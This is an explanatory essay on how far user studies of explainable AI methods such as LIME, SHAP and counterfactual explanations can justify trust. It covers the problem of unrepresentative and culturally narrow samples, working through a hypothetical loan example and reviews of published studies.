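# Trust in explainable AI and the evidence for it: what unrepresentative user studies can and cannot show

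## How a user study can justify trust in an explanation method

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. It develops explanation methods, which are techniques that give people reasons for a model's output or information about it. Many accurate models compute their outputs from so many interacting numbers that even their engineers cannot trace how an input leads to a result. Banks, hospitals and employers still use such models in decisions that matter a good deal to the people affected.

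Whether an explanation works depends partly on its reader, so researchers run user studies. Participants see a system's explanations, and the researchers record what they understand, decide, trust or prefer. Other people, the stakeholders, then rely on the results. They include the developer who picks a method, the company that buys it, the regulator, the loan officer or doctor who works with it, and the applicant or patient who lives with the decision. Few of them will read the study. They more often see a claim like "users understood the explanations", which is based on the particular people who took part.

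In a user study, the sample is the people who took part. The study population is everyone the researchers could have recruited, for instance Americans who do small paid tasks on a crowdsourcing website. The target population is the people someone wants to apply the result to, such as all loan applicants.

### One loan refusal, explained three ways

For example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model gives the application a score of 0.35, and the bank refuses it because it lends only at 0.5 or above. What should an explanation of the refusal look like?

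One answer is a list of feature scores, which show how much each detail of the application counted for or against it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used way of producing them. The software makes many altered copies of the application, runs each through the bank's model and records the score. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores. Copies that resemble the real application count for more in the fitting, and only a handful of features stay in the sum. Their weights are the explanation, and here they show income counting strongly against the application, time in the current job somewhat against it, and repayment record slightly in its favour. LIME needs no access to the model's internal workings, and its weights describe the model's behaviour only for applications similar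 to this one.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gets its scores from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the model's average score before anything is known about the applicant, say 0.60. It then adds the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected score. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages each feature's change over all possible orders. The averages might be −0.20 for income, −0.10 for time in the job and +0.05 for the repayment record, which bring 0.60 down to exactly 0.35, the applicant's score. LIME's weights, with its usual settings, are not guaranteed to add up to the score in this way.

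A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome, rather than giving weights. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. The general form they propose gives the values of the variables that led to the model's score, and other values that would have led to a different score with everything else constant. Ideally the change is the smallest one that alters the outcome, although several different changes may be more useful to the applicant than the smallest one alone.

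The third kind is a reason in plain language. US credit law has long required lenders to send rejected applicants a short list of principal reasons, usually no more than four, and the official sample form includes "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A notice may also cite "length of residence", which is vaguer still because the applicant has to work out whether it was too short.

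Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the two kinds of explanation have different purposes, so a counterfactual is not just a more exact version of a principal reason. A principal reason justifies a decision by telling people which factors dominated it. A counterfactual tells them what to do next time, and may omit a factor that weighed heavily against them. It can also mislead them, because the change it recommends may affect other factors. An applicant who raises her income by changing employers also resets her time in the job, so she may be rejected again even at the income the explanation gave.

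The purpose of an explanation determines what a study of it would need to test, and its form determines which readers can use it. Interpreting a column of signed decimals takes skill that understanding a sentence about income does not. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they noted that machine learning specialists may be able to read a small diagram of probabilities, while lay people may be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

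### What researchers measure

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and sorted them by what the researchers had recorded, which varied considerably.

Researchers can measure understanding by asking participants whether they understand the model or by testing them. In the most common test, forward simulation, the participant sees a new application and predicts what the model will do with it. In another, the participant changes an application so that the model would approve it. Decision accuracy is the share of decisions people get right when they can see the AI's advice. Reliance is how often they follow that advice. The informative cases are those where the advice is wrong, because following it then is overreliance. Researchers measure stated trust with questionnaires, sometimes with a single item such as "I trust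 the system's decision". They also collect ratings of satisfaction and preference.

These measures gave different results in the papers that Rong and colleagues surveyed. Explanations generally improved people's sense that they understood the model, but had mixed effects on tested understanding and on trust. A claim that "users understood" therefore means different things depending on how the study measured understanding. If participants rated their own understanding at six out of seven, that is decent evidence that they felt informed, but it gives a regulator little evidence about whether applicants can spot a mistaken refusal.

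Reliance is also an imperfect measure of trust. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that depends on other factors too. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. When nothing is at stake, people may rely on a system without trusting it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues hold that trust exists only where the person accepts some risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness. A crowd worker paid a fixed fee to judge hypothetical loans, for example, risks very little by making a bad decision.

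### Warranted trust and calibrated trust

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Trust in the explanation method is different from both. A loan officer can accept a model's refusal while doubting the reasons given for it, or overturn the refusal because she trusts those reasons. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined whether LIME's own explanations can be trusted. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so its weights are uncertain, and an unreliable explanation is a poor basis for judging the model.

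Someone who trusts an explanation method usually believes that its explanations match what the model did and that they help the people who receive them. Researchers can check much of the first belief by computer, without participants, and can test the second with user studies. A method can do well on one and badly on the other, since it is easy to produce a clear, persuasive explanation that is false.

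Jacovi and colleagues argue that all trust in AI is trust that the system will keep some "contract", meaning a specific behaviour that the person expects of it in a specific context. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. They wrote about AI models, but the idea carries over fairly easily to explanation methods. The contract must be more specific than "this method is good", for example "this method helps loan officers catch the model's mistakes".

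On one definition, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If users trust an accurate model because of its attractive interface, their trust is unwarranted, since they would trust a bad model with the same interface just as much. An experiment could test for this by measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. If trust did not change, it did not depend on the model's quality. The equivalent for an explanation method would be to replace the real explanations with plausible nonsense and see whether participants notice.

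Warranted trust can still be far too strong. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that a causal link between trustworthiness and trust does not determine how much trust is right. Trust must also be calibrated, which in Lee and See's older sense means that its level matches what the system can do. A higher level is overtrust, and a lower one is distrust. Lee and See add that trust can apply to one function of a system or to all of it, and to the present moment or the long run. A stakeholder, however, can seldom observe what an explanation method can do and has to rely on evidence about it. For her, trust is calibrated when its strength and scope match that evidence.

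Neither property guarantees the other. Ferrario and Loi note that calibrated trust need not be warranted, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise allows for trust that is appropriate without being warranted. For example, a buyer who trusts a good method the right amount because of its brochure has been lucky, since the brochure for a bad method would have been much the same.

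Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations can make an algorithm and its user more reliable together, though they do nothing for the reliability of an algorithm already in use. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion. The explanation highlights the pixels that mattered most to the AI's conclusion, and they lie well away from the lesion. The dermatologist concludes that the AI is wrong in this case and follows her own judgment. The patient benefits, but only because the dermatologist knew what a relevant pixel would look like. The same picture might have achieved nothing if shown to the patient. If explanations improve pairs of machine and person, then a user study's finding is about the pairs it tested, and how well it generalizes depends on how closely other users resemble the participants.

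### From the sample to the stakeholder

Jacovi and colleagues argue that an evaluation supports trust in a model only if its cases match those the model will handle later. A user study samples participants as well as cases, so by the same condition the participants must match the people who will later use the explanations.

Researchers recruit a sample, measure something, and infer a result for the study population. They or their readers then extend it to a target population. The researchers state the result in a paper, and a stakeholder reads it and adjusts her trust. Each of these steps can go wrong. Volunteers may be unusually keen on technology. Crowd workers may differ from loan applicants in ways that affect how they read an explanation. The researchers may have measured satisfaction and written "understanding". They may also turn "our participants understood the explanations" into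 "users understand the explanations". This is an overgeneralization, a conclusion broader than the evidence and reasons given for it support. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found conclusions this broad in most of the 220 papers they reviewed. A buyer who reads "users" will naturally think of her own customers.

As Peters and Carman observe, a finding that participants understood a system's outputs can serve as evidence that the system meets an ethical requirement of explainability, which makes it easier to deploy the system more widely. The buyer then trusts the system more broadly than the evidence supports, even if everyone involved was honest and the participants did understand the outputs.

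### A weighted average

A hypothetical example shows how an unrepresentative sample can mislead. Suppose researchers ask people to judge loan applications with an AI's advice. A random half see explanations with the advice, and the rest see only the advice. Explanations raise the share of correct decisions by 12 percentage points among people with technical training. They lower it by 4 points among everyone else, perhaps because a display full of numbers looks authoritative to people who cannot check it.

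The effect that a study reports is usually an average over everyone in it, and that average obeys a simple formula:

average effect = sum over groups of (group's share × effect in that group)

If 75% of the sample has technical training, as might happen with computer science students and their friends, the researchers will find

(0.75 × 12) + (0.25 × −4) = 9 − 1 = +8 points.

Now let a bank give the explanations to the public, of whom 10% have such training:

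(0.10 × 12) + (0.90 × −4) = 1.2 − 3.6 = −2.4 points.

A paper could truthfully report that explanations improved people's decisions even though the bank's customers would make 24 fewer correct decisions per thousand with explanations than without them. The average of +8 is correct for a population that is three-quarters technically trained, but the average effect becomes negative when the trained share falls below 25%.

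The pattern is plausible. *Social Explainability of AI* (2022) compared technical explanations, social explanations and a combination of the two. Among people with high digital literacy, more technical information was associated with higher trust. Trust was lowest among people with low digital literacy who got purely technical explanations. The study measured trust, not correct decisions, so it doesn't support the particular numbers above, but it does show that which explanation comes out ahead depends on who takes part.

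A bigger study does not help. Suppose each participant judges one application and accuracy is near 50%. With n people in each arm of the experiment, the 95% confidence interval (the usual allowance for chance error) for the difference in accuracy between arms extends about 1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) on either side of the estimate. With 10,000 people per arm, that is ±1.4 percentage points.

| People in each arm | 95% interval around +8 | Does it contain −2.4? |
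|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5.9 to +21.9 | Yes |
| 1,000 | +3.6 to +12.4 | No |
| 10,000 | +6.6 to +9.4 | No |

As the sample grows, the interval narrows around +8, the true value for people like those in the sample. The 10.4-point gap between sample and target does not change. The smallest of the three studies is therefore the least misleading for the bank, because its interval is wide enough to include the right answer. Peters and Carman make the general point that larger random samples are more representative, but a large sample may still be homogeneous in the traits that matter.

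How much a stakeholder should trust the published +8 also depends on how closely their population resembles the study's sample. A software firm that wants explanations for its own engineers can expect +12. An applicant without technical training should expect to do worse with the explanations than without them, despite the positive average.

### When reweighting can rescue a result

If the researchers had recorded who had technical training, they could have corrected their figure without recruiting anyone else. They would estimate the effect separately for people with and without training, then weight the two estimates by each group's share of the target population. This method, called reweighting, gives −2.4.

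Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In the study with 10,000 people per arm, only 2,500 in each arm lack training, and those 2,500 now receive nine-tenths of the weight. The interval widens from ±1.4 to about ±2.5, so the corrected result runs from −4.9 to +0.1. Even 20,000 participants are not quite enough to show that the explanations do harm, which helps explain why studying effects within subgroups requires such large samples.

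Reweighting also works only if the researchers know the moderators, which are the traits of users or features of the setting that change an explanation's effect. Suppose that experience matters as well as technical training. Among people without training, those who have handled loan applications before gain 2 points from explanations, while the rest lose 10. If the untrained part of the sample is split evenly between these groups, its average effect is −4, as before, and the researchers see nothing wrong. But if nine in ten untrained members of the public have never handled a loan application, their average effect is −8.8. The effect on the public as a whole is then about −6.7, but reweighting by training alone would still give −2.4.

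An unrepresentative sample distorts the average effect only if it differs from the target population in how common some trait is, and that trait changes the effect. If explanations raised everyone's score by 8 points, a study of only engineers would give the right estimate for pensioners. A result from an unrepresentative sample may therefore still be right, but there is reason to ask which traits might change the effect.

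Every group in the target population must also appear in the sample, because weighting cannot supply an estimate for a group that was not studied. The larger the missing group, the more uncertain the overall average. If the group makes up 10% of the target population, and the effect on it could be anything from −20 to +20 points, the overall average is uncertain by 2 points either way. A regulator may be able to accept that uncertainty, but the study provides no evidence about the effect on members of the missing group.

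Finally, the effects within each group have to stay the same between the study and actual use. Jacovi and colleagues similarly require that the evaluation data be representative, that conditions drift very little over time, and that the measure stand for the contract in question. When the bank retrains its model, the explanations change too. Loan officers have a queue of applicants, whereas the study participants had a quiet half-hour. After a month of daily use, some of the untrained may have learned to read the scores, and others may have stopped looking at them. Any of these differences could change the −4, and because 90% of the public is in the untrained group, each point of change would shift the bank's result by 0.9 points.

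## What reviews of hundreds of user studies found about samples and claims

Reweighting a result, as in the loan example, only works if the researchers recorded who had technical training. Most don't record this, judging by Peters and Carman's review of 220 papers. Peters and Carman also checked whether researchers justified their sample sizes and how broadly they generalized their results.

### How Peters and Carman sorted the papers

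In July 2022 the reviewers searched two large databases of published research, Scopus and Web of Science, and an archive of papers not yet published in journals. They combined 15 variants of terms like "explainable AI" with terms like "user study" and got 2,523 results, 535 of them duplicates. After reading titles and abstracts, they excluded another 1,782. They left out papers that were not in English, gave only a preliminary analysis, or had five participants or fewer. To the remaining 206 they added 14 frequently cited papers found through the first set, for a total of 220. All but five date from 2018 or later. Among the 220 papers, 126 used only quantitative methods, 27 used only qualitative methods such as interviews, and the rest used both.

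The scope of a paper's conclusions was the hardest thing to judge. Peters and Carman labelled a paper "restricted" if the researchers limited their conclusions to their participants, to a particular population such as US users, or to "many" people, or if they reported their findings in the past tense. They labelled it "unrestricted" if the abstract, results, discussion or conclusion contained even one claim about users, people or experts in general, or one whose wording implied that it held across contexts and times.

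One of their examples of an unrestricted claim is "Explanations lead people to view errors as being 'less incorrect'". In their restricted version, explanations "led participants" to view errors that way. Those two changed words turn a claim about people in general into a report of what happened in a study.

The two reviewers classified every paper separately and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappas ranged from .71 to .90, depending on what they were judging. Two outsiders then applied the rules about scope to a quarter of the papers, and their kappas against the reviewers' labels were .66 and .74. If both sides label about 68% of papers unrestricted, they will agree on about 57% of papers by chance, and a kappa of .66 means they agreed on roughly 85%. The labels are therefore fairly reproducible,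 although another reader would have chosen the other label for perhaps one paper in seven.

### Broad claims and unexplained sample sizes

In 194 of the 220 papers (88.2%), the researchers gave no reason for their sample size. Peters and Carman accepted a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. They also accepted weaker reasons, such as a rule of thumb or a limited budget, and, for interviews, the point at which new participants stop adding new ideas. None of the 27 qualitative papers included any of these. Pilot studies might be excused for this, but the researchers described their work as preliminary or exploratory in only 11 papers.

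Researchers drew unrestricted conclusions in 150 papers (68.2%), and in 127 of those they had not justified the sample size.

Broad conclusions would be less worrying if they came from bigger studies. Peters and Carman tested whether they did, using the 126 quantitative papers, 99 of which drew broad ("unrestricted") conclusions. They ranked the papers by sample size and compared the two groups' average ranks. The unrestricted papers ranked somewhat higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .061, against the usual threshold of .05).

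In 152 of the reviewed papers, the researchers had tested only lay users, typically crowd workers or students. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that people with a technical background respond differently to explanations. Yet in 107 of the 152 papers there was no sign that the researchers had asked participants about their technical background, and in 84 of those 107 they still drew unrestricted conclusions. Stakeholders have most reason to be wary of these 84 papers, because the "lay users" may have included many programmers or none, and nobody can now reweight the results to find out how much this mattered.

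### Do most of these papers really overgeneralize?

Peters and Carman conclude that user studies often make claims that are too broad. They labelled 68.2% of papers unrestricted, but a single broad sentence was enough to earn that label, however careful the researchers had been elsewhere. Peters and Carman reply that researchers usually revise a paper many times before it appears, so they presumably think any broad claim that survives is justified. This is reasonable, especially for abstracts, which are often all that a busy buyer reads. But the label doesn't measure how misleading a paper is, because a paper with one careless sentence counts the same as one that makes sweeping claims throughout. The 68.2% is better read as the share of papers with at least one claim that is too broad.

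Whether a claim is labelled unrestricted can also depend on its tense alone. Peters and Carman rewrote seven unrestricted claims to show how researchers could restrict them, and in two they changed only the tense, so that "users prefer" became "users preferred". Probably few buyers would notice the difference.

Another objection is that people make general statements without meaning that they apply to every case. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks don't. A researcher who writes that users prefer short explanations may likewise mean only that they tend to. If so, Peters and Carman have mistaken an ordinary way of talking for a sweeping claim.

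This defends the researcher against the charge of making a claim about every user, but it doesn't help the stakeholder much, because a sentence that allows exceptions still implies that one response is normal. In the loan example, "Explanations improve people's decisions" would be a fair generalization about the sample, most of whom had technical training, but it would be false of the bank's customers, most of whom would be exceptions. The sentence doesn't specify which population the researchers meant.

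The comparison of sample sizes is the weakest part of Peters and Carman's argument. They reason that if all the broad claims had been well supported, the papers making them would have had larger samples. The difference in sample size was not significant (p = .061), but that is not evidence that there was no relationship. Their statistics imply that a randomly chosen unrestricted quantitative paper would have a larger sample than a randomly chosen restricted one about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. When they excluded the 14 papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, the difference became significant (p = .027).

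They reply that they wanted to know how researchers generalize when left to themselves, and that peer-reviewed papers partly reflect what reviewers allow. That is reasonable for a question about researchers' habits, but a regulator who relies mainly on peer-reviewed papers will care more about the second result. The detailed counts for the peer-reviewed papers are unreliable, however, and the figures in the main text are safer. The appendix gives the number of peer-reviewed papers that justified their sample size as 36 in one line and as either 25 or 181 in another, but only 26 of all 220 papers did so.

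Even a strong relationship would not have settled the matter, since large samples can be as unrepresentative as small ones. In Peters and Carman's counts, researchers who drew broader conclusions were, if anything, more careful about sample size. They justified it in 23 of the 150 papers with unrestricted conclusions, compared with only 3 of the 70 with restricted ones. This is probably because quantitative researchers more often both generalize broadly and justify their sample sizes. They drew broad conclusions in 79% of their papers, against 54% for the rest, and none of the purely qualitative researchers justified a sample size.

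Peters and Carman did not investigate whether the broad conclusions were false, and an overgeneralization may still turn out to be true. A stakeholder who reads an overgeneralized claim should therefore question how far the finding extends before questioning the finding itself.

### Three principles, and statements of constraints on generality

Peters and Carman propose three principles for journals and researchers. The first is that journals should require a power analysis, or some other reason for the sample size, wherever feasible. This would catch studies that are too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point improvement when accuracy is near 50%, researchers need about 610 people in each arm. But a study of that size would still mislead the bank, even though it would satisfy the principle.

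Their second principle, that researchers should report relevant background, would have helped. Researchers would ask participants about their technical background and consider other traits that might affect the results, such as gender. They would also explain which traits they adjusted for and which they left out, because adjusting for too few can produce false positives and adjusting for too many can hide real effects. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, go into more detail, proposing that researchers separately report participants' expertise in the subject, in AI and in data analysis. A doctor may know a lot about medicine but very little about AI or data analysis, so a single label like "expert" would hide information a hospital needs.

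The third principle is to use "generalization checks". Peters and Carman suspect that researchers overgeneralize partly because they need to persuade journals, funders and policymakers that their work matters, and partly because short formats leave no room for qualifications. They suggest a checklist that reminds researchers to use qualifiers such as "US users" and to consider writing in the past tense. They also want papers to state the limits on their generality.

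That last idea comes from psychology. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) observed in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* that psychologists draw conclusions from samples of people, situations and materials, but few papers identify the population the conclusions are about, so readers tend to assume the broadest one. Simons and colleagues proposed that the discussion section of every empirical paper should state the constraints on generality by naming the target population and giving reasons to think the result applies to it.

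For the loan study, the statement might read: "We tested US crowd workers, three-quarters of whom had technical training, on hypothetical loan applications. We expect similar results from technically trained adults judging similar applications. We do not know whether people without such training would benefit. We have no reason to think that the results depend on participants' age." A bank reading this could see that the study was not about its customers.

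The sentence about age also matters because, under the definition in FORRT's open-research glossary entry *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, readers may assume that any condition the researchers leave out doesn't affect whether the result would replicate. Researchers who omit age are in effect predicting that older people will respond the same way, and others can test that prediction. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) adds that when a second team fails to get the same result, the two sides have much less to argue about if the original researchers listed in advance the conditions a new study must meet to count as a replication. An ecologist's post in SORTEE's *Is overstatement of generality an Open Science issue?* (2017) shows that some ecologists were also interested in these statements.

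In these statements, researchers can only list the limits they know about. If they don't suspect that experience with loan applications changes the effect, they won't mention it. They can also acknowledge a limitation and carry on as before. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice. The participants in 20 of them were lay people or crowd workers. In about half of the 22, the researchers acknowledged the limits of recruiting lay people for tasks that had little to do with their expertise or interests. The samples averaged about 309 people, so small samples were not the problem.

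### Most explanation methods never reach a user study

Peters and Carman reviewed only papers that contained a user study. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to find out how common such papers are. They worked with a professional librarian to design a search of Scopus, which returned 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They then narrowed the search to papers with phrases like "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract, which left 253. Three people scored each paper and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the other 237, they found 128 in which researchers had tested explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

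The figure is almost certainly too low. The narrower search looked for words like "human" or "user" just before words like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it missed any abstract that mentioned a "user study" and used none of the other phrases. Peters and Carman had already found 220 papers with user studies by mid-2022. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607, which would be about 3% of the papers that Suh and colleagues started with, although the two teams searched differently.

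Suh and colleagues accept that their search was imprecise, but even a tenfold error would bring the share of papers with a test on people to only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which put the share at one in five. The figure evidently depends a lot on which papers are included, and also on what qualifies as a test. Nora Smith, one of Suh's team, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, that deciding whether a paper used human evaluators "gets messy real fast". By all of these estimates, though, most papers on explanation methods contain no test on people.

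Another of the review's results depends less on the search terms. In 109 of the 237 relevant papers, the researchers used the language of human evaluation in the title or abstract but had not tested the explanations on anyone. Some argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test, while others compared its output with existing human labels. The tests in the other 128 papers were sometimes limited. Researchers did not report the number of participants in 13 of these papers, relied on two or three experts in several, and in some asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable.

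Tests may be scarce partly because researchers put most of their effort into inventing methods. *Position* (2026), which is unrelated to Pičulin's similarly titled paper, used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Researchers proposed a new method in 77% of the papers but formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve in only 11%. Without such a definition, it is hard to know what a user study should measure.

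Researchers sometimes object that a representative sample is too difficult to assemble. Suh and colleagues answer that the standard datasets used to measure the accuracy of AI models are also biased, and nobody stops measuring accuracy because of it. This seems right, since a study of unrepresentative users still provides more evidence than no study. But people often quote accuracy scores as if they applied far beyond the data behind them, and they could overgeneralize from user studies in the same way.

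Pičulin and colleagues assessed the quality of existing user studies and found that most were hard to reproduce, with participants and settings that did not much resemble real ones. Most also lacked a discussion of limitations and a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations. A baseline might be the same AI advice with no explanation. If every participant sees an explanation, researchers cannot tell whether the explanation or the advice helped. Placebo explanations are plausible nonsense that researchers can use to test whether trust is warranted. Pičulin and colleagues were arguing for better studies, and "most" can mean anything from just over half to nearly all. Still, weaknesses this basic would limit what a study can show even if its sample were representative.

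### Who took part and who was missing

The fullest account of who takes part in these studies covers recommender systems, which suggest things such as films, products and restaurants. In *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) searched six databases for papers from 2017 to 2022 and narrowed nearly 130,000 results to 124 papers containing 158 user studies. They included only papers that tested explanations on users and checked the results for statistical significance. Most participants came from crowdsourcing sites and universities.

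Most researchers recorded something about their participants, but they rarely checked whether the explanations had worked differently for different people, as these counts show.

| Trait | Studies that recorded it | Studies that analysed whether it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 114 | 4 |
| Country or region | 74 | 1 |
| Education | 51 | 4 |
| Technical expertise | 14 | 4 |
| Need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) | 11 | 8 |

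When researchers measured a personality trait like need for cognition, they usually expected it to matter and analysed it. They seem to have collected age and education mainly to describe the sample, though these data would have allowed at least a rough look at subgroup effects.

In most studies the average age was between 20 and 40. Children rarely took part, and it is unclear how many older people did because researchers often put them into a single open-ended age group, such as "above 30" in one study. Of the roughly 50 studies with information on education, 22 recruited only students. Wherever researchers gave a breakdown by education, most participants had a bachelor's degree or were studying for one. Two studies from one research group recorded computer literacy, and 90% of the participants rated theirs as high or very high.

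How much this matters depends on who uses the system. A sample of graduates in their twenties may match the customers of some music services fairly well. But many recommender systems serve almost everyone, and a company that wants to know how its explanations work for retired people, or for those who left school at 16, will find very little in these studies. Wardatzky and colleagues found no earlier work on how well participants in such studies represent real users, so they had nothing to measure the samples against.

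Studies that tested whether user traits made a difference had mixed results. Wardatzky and colleagues collected 165 such results from 31 papers, and a little under half showed a difference. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the differences are probably real, but it is much harder to tell which. Researchers are more likely to report comparisons that find a difference, many of the 165 results come from the same few papers, and failure to find a difference is weak evidence when one of the groups is tiny. In one study, younger participants rated the explanations more highly than older ones did, but only 13 of the 310 participants were over 55. Wardatzky and colleagues treat results like this as ideas for future experiments, and the evidence supports little more than that.

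Studies of other systems have similar gaps. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles with 121 user studies, on systems ranging from medical tools to search engines. Researchers reported participants' knowledge of AI in only 34 of the 121 studies (28%), close to the 30% of lay-user papers in which Peters and Carman found some check of technical background. Samples ranged from 3 to 680 people and averaged 95. If 95 people were split between two groups and each judged one loan application, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 20 percentage points. Having each person judge many applications can reduce that margin, but it would not make the participants more varied.

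Only 23 of the 220 papers in Peters and Carman's review were aimed at experts in the subject of the decision, such as doctors or lawyers, and nine of those were also aimed at technical experts.

The gaps are widest in geography. The recommender-system studies reported a location for only about 40% of participants. Wardatzky and colleagues could trace 7,646 people to a particular country, of whom 3,381 (44%) lived in the United States and 967 in Japan, the next largest group. Very few participants lived in Africa, Central and South America, Eastern Europe or South-East Asia. A separate review by Peters and Carman examines whether researchers take cultural differences into account.

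## Whether explanations tested on Western participants suit people elsewhere

The large share of Americans in these studies matters to a bank in India only if its customers respond to explanations differently from Americans. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, argue that such differences probably exist, because psychologists have found that people in different cultures explain behaviour differently. They also checked whether the researchers behind 206 user studies had considered this possibility.

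### Internal and external explanations

An internal explanation of someone's behaviour is based on something about the person, such as a belief, a desire or a character trait. An external explanation is based on circumstances, social roles or norms. If a man robs a bank, greed is an internal explanation and poverty is an external one. Saying that a nurse helps a patient because that is a nurse's job is also an external explanation.

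In the psychological studies that Peters and Carman cite, Americans leaned towards internal explanations, while people in India, Korea, China and Saudi Arabia leaned towards external ones. Peters and Carman connect this difference with individualism and collectivism. People in individualist cultures tend to see the self as separate from others, while people in collectivist cultures tend to see it as connected to others. Individualist cultures are mostly found in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries.

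People in different countries can explain the same act very differently. In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, about 120 people in Los Angeles and Seoul judged six cases of wrongdoing. They rated whether the situation or the wrongdoer's personal qualities had done more to cause the act, with higher scores giving more weight to the situation. The average score was 3.40 in Los Angeles and 7.06 in Seoul. The standard deviations were 1.42 and 0.62, so the answers from the two cities can hardly have overlapped.

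Most explanation methods designed for lay users identify, after a model has produced an output, which factors inside the model led to it. These explanations often describe the model as if it had a mind, with words like "thinks", "knows" and "confident". Some researchers recommend this because, they argue, people expect explanations in terms of beliefs and desires and find them short and easy to follow. Peters and Carman reply that none of these researchers considered whether people in every culture expect such explanations.

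Peters and Carman conclude that people in collectivist cultures, who make up 70% of the world's population according to a 1995 estimate, may often prefer or even need explanations that refer more to context, rules and other people. These people may find the usual explanations unsatisfying and trust them less. Peters and Carman make an exception for programmers, who need to see a model's internals to fix it.

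One of Peters and Carman's examples comes from Wiski, a system that recommends exercises to learners. The original explanation was "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" Their external version is "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!"

The new sentence removes the word "thinks" and also replaces a judgment about this learner with evidence about other learners. If an experiment found that Korean users preferred it, the researchers would not know which change had caused the preference. A developer would want to know, because deleting "thinks" takes a minute, while citing evidence about other learners may require a different explanation method. The external version would also misdescribe the model if Wiski had ignored other learners when it chose the exercise.

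Another of their pairs changes only the framing. In the original, a program called ShapeBot "knows" the answer because it "realizes" certain things about the case. In the external version, ShapeBot's task is to give that answer when those things are present. Users learn the same facts about the case from both versions, so the experiment would be cleaner, but it would test a narrower idea.

It is also less clear than it seems which explanations are internal. Peters and Carman count feature scores as internal because the scores are supposed to capture how the model weighs its inputs. But when LIME gives low income as the main reason for refusing a loan, that reason concerns the applicant's circumstances, just as poverty was the external explanation of the bank robbery. A clearly external explanation of the refusal would be that the bank has a rule against lending below a score of 0.5, or that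 it has cut back its lending this year. Applicants in collectivist cultures may therefore have less trouble with feature scores than with a chatbot that talks about what it thinks.

### How often researchers considered culture

Peters and Carman drew these papers from the same search as the 220 in their earlier review, so the two reviews must cover mostly the same papers. The share of papers with broad conclusions is about the same in both, but this adds almost nothing because the reviews aren't independent evidence.

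In 183 of the 206 papers in the review (88.8%), researchers focused on internal explanations. They considered external explanations, which cite things like social rules or context, in only seven papers, and in none did they compare how people respond to the two kinds. In 193 papers (93.7%), they showed no awareness that cultural differences might limit how far their results apply.

Researchers gave no country or region for their participants in 99 papers (48.1%). Of the other 107 papers, 87 (81.3%) had only WEIRD samples. Participants came from the United States in 53 papers, the United Kingdom in 13 and Germany in 12. They came from China in five, India in four and Africa, with no country specified, in one.

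Because 99 of the 206 papers are missing from the count, the true share of WEIRD-only samples could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the 99 had such a sample, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably towards the upper end. In *How WEIRD is CHI?*, Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) examined 2,768 papers from CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, all with human participants. They found that researchers rarely gave details of participants' country when readers could assume it was the United States. If researchers in explainable AI have the same habit, many of the 99 samples were American.

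Linxen and colleagues also provide evidence independent of Peters and Carman's two reviews, which are not independent of each other. Their study covers a wider field. They found that 73% of the conference's findings came from Western samples, while Western countries have less than 12% of the world's population. More than half of the world's countries did not appear in five years of papers. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, likewise found mostly Western samples in its field. The review suggests that including only publications in English made the skew look worse. Peters and Carman also included only publications in English, and they note that the recent growth of AI research in China may have produced many user studies that they missed.

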